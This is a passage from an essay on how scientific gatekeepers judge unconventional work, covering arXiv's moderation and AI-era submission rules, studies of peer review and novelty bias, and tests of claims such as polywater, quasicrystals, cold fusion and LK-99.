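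This check takes minutes, but only a reviewer who knows about 2SAT can make it. Similarly, Aaronson has rejected papers unread because they contradicted an impossibility theorem he had spent four months proving. Judges who lack the framework can use only signs about the author and the prose. These signs are the easiest to fake and the most likely to count against a sound paper from an outsider.

### How arXiv screens papers

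arXiv is a website for preprints, papers that journals have not yet reviewed. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991. The sociologist Luis Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, reports that 70–80% of physics journal papers appear there first, so a physicist whose paper arXiv turns away loses many readers. Its moderators do not referee papers, and they work fast. In 2016, according to Nautilus, a paper that arrived before 4 p.m. on a weekday was due online at 8 p.m., which sometimes gave a moderator only four hours to object.

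arXiv first requires an author who is new to a subject category to get an endorsement from an established author in that field. The endorser should know the author or see the paper, but arXiv doesn't expect a detailed reading. It asks endorsers to turn down people who are unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field or whose work is unconnected to current research. Ginsparg described arXiv's community to Reyes-Galindo as "our friends and the friends of our friends". For many years, an email address from a university or research institute was usually enough for automatic endorsement.

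Software then checks the files for technical problems, compares the wording with that of earlier papers, and suggests a category. Volunteer moderators, specialists in each field, see the results. If neither the software nor a moderator flags a paper, it goes online automatically. The moderators Reyes-Galindo interviewed looked mainly for familiar names, standard topics and methods, and suitable references. They sometimes glanced at an abstract and very rarely read a whole paper, although one had spent two or three hours on a few difficult cases.

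arXiv holds back flagged papers for a closer look. A moderator can then release a paper, move it to another specialist category, reject it, or send it to general physics or general mathematics. Officially the last two are ordinary categories, but many physicists regard general physics, or "gen-ph", as a place for crank work. Moderators are told to accept a paper when in doubt, and one recalled rejecting three to five in ten years. In the year to June 2015, arXiv rejected just under 1% of physics submissions outright, and by Nautilus's count, 302 of the more than 100,000 papers on the whole site ended up in gen-ph.

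An author can appeal to the original moderator and then to a second one. arXiv gives no feedback with its final decision, and it sometimes requires acceptance by a conventional journal before it considers an appeal. Reyes-Galindo points out that this makes arXiv harder to get into than a mainstream journal in the most contested cases.

### What the classifier detects

Ginsparg wrote the sorting program to save moderators time, not to judge quality. It is a naive Bayesian classifier, which applies Bayes' rule to words. For each category, the program looks up how often each technical word in the new paper occurs in papers that moderators have already placed in that category. It then multiplies these frequencies together as if the words were independent. A paper that often uses "black hole" and "horizon" gets a high score for gravitational physics and a low one for databases.

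Occasionally, a paper scored badly in every category. Ginsparg found that many of these papers were what he calls fringe work, and he was surprised that a program built to recognize subjects seemed to be detecting quality. He then threw out the technical words and counted only very common ones, such as "and", "or" and "that". A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces these counts to a few numbers, which place each paper as a point on a map. Physics papers gather in one region and computer science papers in another, while fringe papers tend to lie outside the clusters. Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo that he had inadvertently built "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering".

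His explanation is that people who train in a field and read its papers learn to write in a characteristic way, even in their use of conjunctions, and that outsiders don't pick it up. The classifier therefore measures whether an author has belonged to a research community. That is some evidence of soundness, because training prevents many mistakes, but a capable newcomer or someone who combines two distant fields may also write in an unusual way. For this reason, arXiv has a person look at the outliers instead of rejecting them automatically.

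Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, worked with Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo to find the limits of this method. In *A note concerning primary source knowledge*, they ran four papers through arXiv's filters to see whether the software could tell normal papers from controversial ones and from ones past their "sell-by date". They concluded that the filters catch papers on fringe topics but cannot tell which technical papers experts take seriously. A trained physicist who defends an abandoned idea can use the same vocabulary as other physicists. Four papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that good technical prose can get an idea past the software after specialists have given up on it.

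Moderators also can't treat the classifier as an independent second opinion, because they see its scores before they decide, and programmers use their decisions to update it. If moderators tend to distrust some style of writing, the program can pick up this bias and produce scores that seem to support it. Reyes-Galindo did not measure how much the scores influence moderators, and the moderators resisted the idea that the scores influence them.

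### Papers on the wrong side of the filter

Reyes-Galindo also interviewed people whom the filters had stopped. One, whom he calls Sisyphus, had been applying an unusual kind of mathematics to theoretical physics since the 1970s. Sisyphus had held temporary posts at about a dozen highly ranked universities and had often posted in arXiv's section for high-energy theory. Then he wrote a paper claiming to solve one of the field's biggest mysteries, in a style he admits was glib. He later submitted a longer and more sober version, and arXiv rejected it. He says he was told that he had been writing papers of this sort for decades and a referee saw no reason to keep posting them. After a conference published the work in its proceedings, arXiv offered to post it only in gen-ph.

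Nobody has shown that Sisyphus's theory is right, so his case may not be a false rejection, but it does show how people can judge an author instead of a paper. arXiv had moved a different paper, which used similar mathematics, to gen-ph. Another scientist who read that paper did not think its author was a crank, but said that diagrams like the ones in it make physicists think "crackpot" because they show a private mental picture without explaining it. He added that most mathematicians would have trouble even seeing that the paper contained something worth following.

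The physicist Nicolas Gisin complained publicly in 2015 after arXiv rejected a paper by two of his students, who argued that nothing can fall into a black hole. The students were outside the usual circle of black-hole researchers. arXiv took months to reject the first paper and rejected a second so quickly that Gisin suspected a blacklist. Ginsparg denied that one exists and thought the papers contained elementary errors. The students never appealed. *Physics Letters A*, a refereed journal, later published the first paper, but referees can err too, so publication doesn't settle whether it was sound.

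arXiv seems to have made a clearer mistake with a paper by the astrophysicist Phillip Helbig. The *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, a leading astronomy journal, published his review of a problem about the early universe, but arXiv refused to list it under astrophysics and moved it to gen-ph. According to Baez and Helbig (2022), Helbig waited more than three months for a reason, which he believes was not the real one, and his appeal failed after more than four months. Baez, who wrote the crackpot index, calls Helbig's paper a good review of some very important problems. Helbig wants arXiv to accept any paper from a major journal into the matching category, and to let someone outside arXiv decide appeals.

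These cases come from people with a grievance, and no one has counted how many good papers the filters stop. Lee Smolin, a theoretical physicist, told Nautilus that he knew of three in his own field. Even the critics Reyes-Galindo consulted agreed that arXiv works well most of the time. They included the founder of viXra, a rival site open to almost anyone. Some of the ideas behind quantum computing and quantum encryption came out of a 1970s counterculture that mixed physics with psychics and mysticism, and the historian David Kaiser doubts that arXiv would have accepted some of the more colourful ones.

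### When fluent prose became cheap

These screens relied on outsiders being unable to write like insiders. Ranjit Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientific work, reports how Ginsparg learned that this was no longer true. On a hiking trail, Ginsparg's son asked a language model on his phone how to publicize a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced an abstract and a complete paper in LaTeX, the common form of TeX, with figures and references but no technical content. It also recommended arXiv and advised registering with an institutional email address. Its answers addressed Aaronson's first sign, the prose and the credential.

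Before language models, a moderator could often judge a paper in one look. Ginsparg says that moderators objected to a title like "Einstein is wrong" because the author usually showed no understanding of why the claim was so improbable, or of the work that had already addressed it, and not because the claim was new. Now an unsound paper's abstract and even single paragraphs may look reasonable, and a moderator finds the missing steps only by trying to follow the logic. If unsound papers read like professional work as often as sound ones do, the likelihood ratio of professional prose is 1, and the moderator learns nothing from it. Ginsparg thinks polished prose could even count against a paper.

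arXiv's rejection rate, long low and stable, has climbed sharply since 2023. Ginsparg attributes the surge mainly to new submitters. Some are padding their publication lists, while others sincerely believe in a discovery that a chatbot has encouraged. The number of papers that arXiv holds for review has risen even faster than the number it rejects, according to CERN Courier (2026), and each hold takes up staff and moderators' time.

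Total submissions to arXiv have also grown. Kat Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), written for arXiv, reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, with almost 9,000 support requests that month. Many of the extra papers may be good, since AI tools also speed up real research and arXiv allows authors to use them.

### New rules for authors

arXiv responded with a series of rules. In October 2025 its computer science section announced, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that it would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv had complained, as 404 Media reported, that many of the reviews it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies". A review article needs no experiment or proof, so a language model can produce a plausible one very cheaply. The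 rule leaves the judging to journals and conferences.

On 21 January 2026, arXiv stopped letting first-time authors submit papers on the basis of an institutional email address alone. They now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, unless they have already posted in the same section. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told the journalist Nicola Jones (2026) that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. The mathematics section still endorses some people automatically, but only if they have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author has already submitted, according to arXiv's guide *Math Endorsement*.

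In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote. His post, quoted by 404 Media, gave as examples references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to change a summary. After the year, a banned author's papers must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept them. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that arXiv will require this only in some cases, and that the restriction typically ends after three such papers.

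An invented reference is a useful warning sign because anyone can look it up without knowing the field. Dietterich argues that if a paper contains one, readers can't trust anything in it. That is a reasonable ground for refusing to spend time on the paper, though an author who is careless with references could still have a correct argument. The sign also disappears once authors check their references. Sigurðsson says that tools for detecting AI text don't stay useful for long, because the models improve and users react to arXiv's measures.

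Enforcement may also be difficult. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly 150,000 invented references on four preprint servers in 2025. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, expects appeals to be a heavy burden if arXiv prosecutes even a small fraction of the offenders. If it prosecutes too few, careless authors will have little reason to stop.

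In October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once, a rule that doesn't depend on telling good papers from bad. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' spare time now determines how much science enters the record, and that rejected papers count towards the limit. So far the limit hasn't reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in the month the limit took effect.

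### Authors with no one to vouch for them

Even before the January rule, people outside universities needed a personal endorsement because they had no institutional address. Those who know no established author may struggle to get an endorsement. In January 2026, one independent researcher wrote to arXiv to argue that endorsement puts such people at a structural disadvantage, and published the exchange as an *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher proposed that arXiv hold unendorsed papers as provisional submissions and review them itself. By the researcher's account, arXiv did not address the argument. When the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions".

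Endorsement is meant to save moderators' time, and the proposal would return the work to them. But the requirement only moves some of that work to people who have little reason to do it for a stranger. Endorsers gain nothing by vouching for an odd paper, and arXiv can suspend their right to endorse. Some still consider requests, including the computer scientist Martin Monperrus, who asks strangers for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review before deciding. An unknown author's access to arXiv can therefore depend on a language model's review, although arXiv tightened endorsement partly to keep out papers written by language models.

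Other sites face the same choice. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, announced closer scrutiny of submissions that look largely AI-generated and admitted that this would catch some legitimate work. arXiv also concedes that its endorsement system may be imperfect. It tells people who can't get an endorsement that they can still post their papers on their own websites or submit them to peer-reviewed journals.

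## Expert peer review and novel work

A paper that passes a journal's first screening usually goes to two or three specialists, who advise the editor whether to publish it. Funding agencies ask similar reviewers to score research proposals. Many scientists suspect that reviewers penalize novel work, and some famous cases fit that suspicion. *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak nuclear force as "too removed from reality". Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, mention this case and ask whether such mistakes are systematic. To find out, researchers need records of both rejected and accepted work, and a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on what the reviewers thought.

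### What became of rejected papers

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals published 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the 62 drew more citations on average than the 757. Papers rejected after peer review also drew more citations than those editors rejected without it. But the 14 most cited papers were all among the rejects, and editors had rejected 12 of them without peer review.

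The result is less damning than it sounds, because if the journals had picked 62 of the 819 published papers at random, they would have missed all 14 of the most cited about one time in three. The journals did better than chance on average, but showed no sign of doing so for the most cited papers. Siler and colleagues suggest that peer review has trouble with unconventional work, though a highly cited medical paper need not be unconventional.

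*Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014) is a reply from the *BMJ*, one of the three journals. Bloom says the reviewers' job is to check whether a study was done properly, and the editors' job is to choose what will interest their readers. The *BMJ*'s editors look for work that could affect clinical practice, and don't try to predict citations. Editors alone made 12 of the 14 decisions, so those decisions are little evidence of how experts react to novel work once they have read it.

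Ecology journals seem to have done better. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that manuscripts one journal had rejected later received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Fewer than 4% were cited more than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. The rejection itself may explain some of that gap, since a paper in a less widely read journal has fewer chances to be cited.

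### Near and distant experts

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how reviewers' knowledge of a subject affects the scores they give the same work, which citation records can't show. They used a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on endocrine disease and received 150 single-author proposals of about six pages each. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished medical scientists from the school as evaluators. Some had published on the disease, some had only a co-author who had, and some had no connection to it. Each rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned, anonymized proposals from 1 to 10.

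A librarian tagged each proposal with keywords from the standard medical vocabulary. The researchers then compared these with the keywords on the evaluator's own papers to measure intellectual distance, meaning how far the proposal's topic was from what the evaluator knew. The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. Proposals were randomly assigned to evaluators, so the closest experts can't have systematically received weaker ones.

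Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists give lower scores to work close to their own because they notice more faults in it. If so, distant judges give higher scores because they miss problems, not because they are more open-minded. If specialists were instead marking down their rivals, scores should have dropped sharply for the very closest work, but they changed steadily with distance, and in the same direction for nearly every evaluator. The effect on rankings was large. When the researchers re-ranked the proposals using only the closest evaluators, the average proposal moved about 32 places out of 150.

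They measured novelty separately, as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. Scores rose slightly with novelty among the less novel proposals, then fell for the most novel fifth. A straight line through the data puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel, but that figure is rough because the real relationship is a curve.

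The novelty result is less secure than the one on distance. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so they adjusted for each proposal's topic, length, author's record and other features. They had this information only for proposals from inside the university, which left 689 of the 2,130 scores. They also concede that very novel proposals may have worse prospects on average, in which case the lower scores would be accurate.

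The closest experts were no harsher on novelty than the distant ones, so replacing specialists with outsiders would not have removed the penalty. Evaluators also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. If a few of them had spotted breakthroughs that the others took for nonsense, scores for novel proposals should have varied more. A funder who looked for hidden breakthroughs among the proposals that split this panel would probably have found nothing special.

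### Novel papers in journals

Novel papers that get published tend to be recognized late. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2016; full study published in a journal in 2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan analysed 1,056,936 research articles from 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list included two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave it a higher score the less the two journals had in common. Only 11% of the papers were novel by this measure. They classed papers with the top 1% of scores in their field as highly novel.

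Over 14 years, the spread of citations was 15% wider for highly novel papers than for papers with no new combination. Highly novel papers also had 40% higher odds of joining the most cited 1% of their field. That raises the chance from roughly 1% to 1.4%, so novelty of this kind is only a weak sign that a paper will be important. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years and more likely from the fourth year on. Their advantage came from citations in other fields.

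Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited) 18% lower than for comparable papers. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that leading journals resist novelty. But they had no record of where the papers were first submitted, and some authors may have first chosen a less prominent journal because it suited an unusual topic.

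Teplitskiy and colleagues studied submission records for 20,538 manuscripts sent to *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, two biology journals, and 6,785 sent to 47 physics journals. They also looked at pairs of journals in each reference list, but they measured how rare a pair was compared with what random citing would produce, and did not require the pair to be new. They based a paper's novelty on its rarest pairs and its conventionality on its typical pairs. A paper can score highly on both if most of its references are standard and a few are unusual.

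The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts in the sample. Other things being equal, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, and 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. The journals therefore favoured papers with something unusual in them, provided the rest looked familiar. *Cell*, however, preferred less conventional papers.

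Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. They sent novel papers out for review more often, and when two papers had equally favourable reviews, they were more likely to accept the novel one, by 18 points at *Cell*. Reviewers were roughly neutral overall, though those at the physics journals slightly favoured novel papers. As in the grant competition, reviewers disagreed no more about novel work than about other work.

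### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different decisions:

| Study | Work examined | Meaning of "novel" | Result for the most novel work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Short proposals for research not yet done | Keywords never paired before | Lower scores |
| Wang and colleagues | Published papers only | Journals never cited together before | Less prominent journals, late recognition, more big successes |
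| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Finished manuscripts | Journals rarely cited together | More acceptances |

Reviewers of a manuscript can see results, while reviewers of a proposal have to bet on the idea. Teplitskiy and colleagues draw on a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom in which this difference alone can reverse a reviewer's preference between surprising and safer ideas. Suppose a reviewer gives a surprising idea a 10% chance of being right. At the proposal stage the estimate stays at 10%, and the reviewer would rather fund something more likely to work. In a finished paper, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises it to 67%. The same evidence raises an idea that started at 90% only to about 99%. The surprising paper changes the reviewer's mind far more, so a reviewer who wants to learn something will prefer it. An unbiased reviewer could therefore reject a novel proposal and,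 if someone else funds the research, accept the resulting paper.

The definitions of novelty also matter. Only about a tenth of the papers that Wang and colleagues studied made any new combination, so the most novel fifth in the journal study probably includes many papers that are only mildly unusual. Journals could favor these papers and still penalize more radical work. The grant evaluators rewarded small amounts of novelty and penalized large ones.

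Missing papers could distort the journal result too. The researchers usually needed a published version to calculate novelty, so they lost about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions. For example, a journal might receive 100 novel and 100 conventional manuscripts and accept 20 of each. If 30 of the rejected novel papers and 60 of the rejected conventional ones later appeared elsewhere, the researchers would see 20 acceptances among 50 novel papers (40%) and 20 among 80 conventional ones (25%). The journal would seem to favour novelty even though it treated both groups alike. The researchers could measure novelty in the original manuscript for some *Cell* submissions, and it also predicted acceptance there, so missing papers are less likely to explain the whole result.

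Studies of successful work alone can't show whether reviewers treated novel proposals fairly or penalized them, because they leave out the rejected proposals. Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, examined 170,000 grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health. They estimated that a paper from a fully novel NSF grant would draw about 76 citations, compared with 29 for a fully conventional one. Novel research may simply be better. But the funded novel proposals would also outperform the rest if reviewers demanded more of novel proposals and funded only the best of them.

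### Changing only the conclusion

An experimenter can avoid these problems by sending different reviewers the same manuscript with one feature changed. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports that Mahoney's reviewers judged manuscripts that contradicted their own theoretical perspective significantly more harshly than manuscripts that supported it. Mahoney also found that the reviewers' comments varied so widely that they hardly seemed to be about the same manuscript.

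EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes a larger trial with 210 reviewers from two orthopaedics journals. The manuscripts were identical except that half reported that a treatment made a difference and half reported that it didn't. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version. They also found more errors in the version that reported no difference and gave its identical methods lower marks.

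In 2000 Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow tested whether reviewers favor orthodox treatments. They sent each of 398 reviewers one of two versions of a short report on treating obesity, identical except that the treatment was orthodox in one and unconventional in the other. In the 141 usable replies, the odds of a high rating for importance were about three times as great for the orthodox version, though the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from just above 1 to about 8. Resch and his colleagues thought the bias was probably too small to keep good unconventional papers out of orthodox journals.

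Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, the same data should leave a reviewer less confident in a treatment that was already implausible, so the reviewer may fairly ask for more evidence. But the plausibility of a conclusion doesn't affect whether the authors used a suitable method or added up their figures correctly. The orthopaedic reviewers were wrong to mark down identical methods because of the result. Reviewers also search more closely for errors when a result is unwelcome, and almost any manuscript contains some.

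### How much is chance

Even unbiased reviewers may disagree with each other. In the grant competition, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested how such disagreement affects final decisions by giving 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, and at that rate two committees choosing at random would have disagreed about 35%. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23%.

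More recent evidence comes from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined 27,142 submissions from 2019 to 2025. About 38% had average scores within half a standard deviation of the point where acceptance and rejection were equally likely. Across that band, the chance of acceptance rose from about 12% to 86%, so slightly more generous reviewers could have reversed many decisions. ICLR did not review the papers twice, so these data can't provide a disagreement rate to compare with the NeurIPS figures.

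Ibrahim and colleagues also looked at how senior reviewers decide these borderline cases. Among papers with equal scores, those with no author from a top-25 institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted. Nearly all of the gap came from papers whose authors had already posted a public preprint, which reveals their names. The researchers then tracked the papers' later outcomes and found no evidence that lesser-known institutions had faced a higher bar. The senior reviewers may have been using the author's affiliation as a prior, as the British Association did when it changed its mind about Lord Rayleigh's paper.

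Chance also complicates an experiment by Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci, who resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Garfield, in *Refereeing and Peer Review*, reports that the journals recognized three and rejected eight of the other nine. Peters and Ceci blamed prejudice against unknown authors, but these journals rejected about 80% of what they received. A pure lottery at that rate would reject at least eight of nine papers about 44% of the time. The experiment shows a problem with peer review, but not whether prejudice or chance caused the rejections.

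If a paper has an even chance at each journal and the decisions are independent, three attempts give it an 88% chance of acceptance somewhere. Repeated attempts don't average out a bias that all reviewers share, or a reputation that follows the paper. Stelmakh and colleagues had 133 inexperienced reviewers, mostly graduate students, each assess one of 19 machine-learning papers. Those told that a similar conference had already rejected the paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale. An unlucky rejection can therefore make the next one more likely.

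Reviewers also influence each other. In an earlier experiment that Stelmakh and colleagues describe, medical researchers scored proposals and then saw random scores presented as those of other reviewers. Nearly half changed their own scores, and all but one of the changes were towards the invented ones. Agreement after a panel discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who judged separately.

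### Work outside the samples

Most of these studies treat later citations as a sign that a decision was right, although a citation shows only that someone noticed the paper. In the behavioural and brain sciences, *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* reports that a journal's impact factor is either unrelated or negatively related to measures of quality such as strength of evidence. It suggests that prominent journals accept weaker evidence when a paper seems novel. If so, the preference that Teplitskiy and colleagues found may lead journals to wrongly accept more papers, as they did Hwang's stem-cell papers.

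The measures of novelty also leave out the work that is hardest to judge, so these studies show only how reviewers treat new combinations of existing ideas. The librarian in the grant competition chose from 26,579 standard keywords, so a proposal built on a concept with no keyword could register only as a combination of old ones. When novelty is measured by counting pairs of cited journals, a manuscript that overturns a theory but cites the usual journals scores as conventional, and one that cites almost nothing may have no score.

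These studies also include few authors from outside the research community and few judges from outside the field. Even the most distant evaluators in the grant competition were leading medical researchers reviewing medical proposals. Nobody has run a comparable trial with manuscripts like those that reached Hodges or the academy in Göttingen, whose terms even specialists may not understand.

The large advantage for conventional papers suggests that such manuscripts would fare badly, because most of their content is unfamiliar. Results may not help them either. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, evidence persuades a sceptical reviewer who understands it. The referee with the 300-page manuscript has a finished proof but can't tell whether it proves anything, so is in much the same position as someone judging a proposal.

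## Testing results instead of the theory behind them

A referee who can't follow a 300-page proof has little else to go on, but many other claims have consequences that people can observe without understanding the theory. In 1958 John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, began treating stomach ulcers as an infection, with a pill that contained antibiotics. He eventually claimed 30,000 patients and almost no failures, but the authorities would not approve the pill. In 1967 he asked the minister of health for a test in which the professors who doubted him would treat 100 patients in a state hospital, half with his pill and half with the usual medicine. He wrote that he would become a laughing stock if his pill failed. The government refused, according to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*.

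A judge can read the result of a test like this without mastering the concepts behind the work. The professors could have counted how many patients recovered while still believing that acid causes ulcers. Lykoudis was right that an infection causes most ulcers, but the officials had reason to doubt him. He had never seen or grown the microbe he blamed, and his notes didn't record how each patient fared. Kimball Atwood, who wrote the article, compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, who promoted an implausible cancer treatment and also relied on testimonials and pleaded for a trial. An official who had only their letters could not have told the two men apart.

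### What makes a test strong

A result that both the new theory and the accepted view predict doesn't help judges choose between them, so the author should pick one that the accepted view makes very unlikely. The author should also name the result in advance, since people can adjust almost any theory to fit a result they already know. A laboratory that hopes to refute the claim should be able to repeat the test, because its staff will look hard for ordinary explanations that an enthusiast might overlook.

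A second laboratory's success is weaker evidence for a claim if that laboratory copied a flaw in the first one's procedure. Suppose that 1 claim in 1,000 is sound, and that 90% of sound claims but only 1% of unsound ones pass a test. If the two laboratories' mistakes are independent, a claim that passes in both has an 89% chance of being sound. If half of the unsound claims that passed the first time would pass again because of the same flaw, that chance is only about 14%.

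### Polywater and quasicrystals

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Russian city of Kostroma, condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes. A few weeks later, the liquid had separated into two parts. Boris Deryagin, who directed a leading institute in Moscow, took over the research. His group found that the denser liquid froze at about −40 °C and boiled at about 200 °C, and he came to believe that it was the most stable form of water. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) recounts that Brian Pethica's laboratory in England followed Deryagin's instructions and got the same liquid. In June 1969 the American spectroscopist Ellis Lippincott and his colleagues published a spectrum of the liquid that matched no known substance. They proposed that the water molecules had joined into a honeycomb, and named the liquid polywater.

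Judges therefore had a repeated experiment, support from eminent scientists and a proposed structure, but little polywater. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* reports that the world's supply would hardly have filled a vodka glass. According to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film*, Pethica himself had warned that nobody could rule out an impure solution until someone made more of it. Sceptics also pointed out that if polywater were the most stable form of water, any ordinary water that touched it should turn into polywater.

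Denis Rousseau, a young scientist at Bell Labs, found high concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride in his polywater samples. After a game of handball, he wrung out his T-shirt and put the sweat in a spectrometer. Its spectrum matched polywater's, and he published the comparison in January 1971. Deryagin did not accept until 1973 that impurities explained the liquid's properties. His own group had found silicon or other contaminants in even its cleanest samples, according to Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973). Because he accepted the correction, polywater was an honest error and not crank work. The early replications had misled people because the other laboratories copied Deryagin's method along with its flaw.

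Dan Shechtman told James Riordon he was afraid that his quasicrystals would become another polywater (Riordon, in *Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry*). In April 1982 he sent a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese and got a ring of ten bright spots. A crystal whose atoms repeat at regular intervals can't produce that pattern, for much the same reason that regular pentagons can't tile a floor. The obvious explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals lie at angles to one another and their patterns overlap.

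Shechtman tested that explanation before publishing. He made images that showed which part of the sample produced each spot, and all the spots came from the same grain. He then narrowed the beam until it covered an area too small to hold several twins, and the whole pattern remained. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011) adds that he and his colleague Ilan Blech explained the pattern by modeling the material as a kind of glass, but later measurements ruled that model out. Meanwhile, the theorists Paul Steinhardt and Dov Levine, who knew nothing of his experiment, had computed the pattern that a quasicrystal should produce, and it matched his almost perfectly.

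Shechtman's colleagues ridiculed him for about two years, and one journal rejected his first paper. But a short version published in November 1984 explained how to make the alloy, and within days scientists were calling to say that they had made it and seen the same thing. Popular accounts make his struggle longer and lonelier than it was. According to Nordic Life Science's *Dan Shechtman*, he later described the criticism as "not that bad" and said the unpleasant period lasted a year and a half.

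Some of the remaining doubt was reasonable. Shechtman's crystals were too small for X-ray diffraction, which is more precise, and fast cooling had left them full of imperfections. An ordinary crystal with a very large repeating unit could have produced a similar pattern, and Linus Pauling proposed several. In 1987 An-Pang Tsai and his colleagues in Japan found an alloy that formed large, nearly perfect quasicrystals. To fit X-ray measurements of such crystals, Pauling's repeating unit would have needed hundreds of thousands of atoms. Pauling never agreed, but Shechtman (2018), in *The Discovery of Quasi-Periodic Materials*, credits an X-ray photograph with convincing the crystallographers, who then changed their definition of a crystal.

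### Cold fusion and LK-99

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to run a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. They measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Physicists replied that fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone standing nearby.

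Laboratories around the world tried the experiment within weeks. Several reported success, though some later retracted their claims, while careful attempts at Caltech, MIT and Britain's Harwell laboratory found neither extra heat nor neutrons. Nathan Lewis of Caltech suggested that uneven temperatures in an unstirred cell could be mistaken for extra heat. That November, a panel advising the US Department of Energy judged the evidence for a new nuclear process unpersuasive. A small group of researchers kept working on cold fusion and argued that the laboratories that failed had not prepared the palladium properly.

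In July 2023 a start-up in Seoul claimed that LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at temperatures up to at least 127 °C. Superconductors carry current without resistance, but all known ones need extreme cold or enormous pressure. The team reported a sudden tenfold drop in resistance and posted a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

Garisto (2023) describes in *Nature* how other scientists explained both effects. Derrick VanGennep, a former physicist who worked in finance, noticed that one edge of the sample seemed to stick to the magnet. He glued iron filings to a pellet of graphite, which is not a superconductor, and it behaved the same way. Prashant Jain, a chemist in Illinois, recognized the temperature of the resistance drop, 104.8 °C, as roughly the point at which copper sulfide changes structure. The Korean recipe produces a lot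 of copper sulfide as a by-product. A Beijing group then made one sample with 5% copper sulfide and another with 70%, and only the second showed the drop.

On 14 August a group in Stuttgart reported making pure crystals of LK-99 without sulfur. The crystals were transparent, purple and highly insulating. The whole matter had taken less than a month, though some physicists still wanted to examine the original samples, which the Korean team had not shared.

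### How long doctors resisted the stomach bacterium

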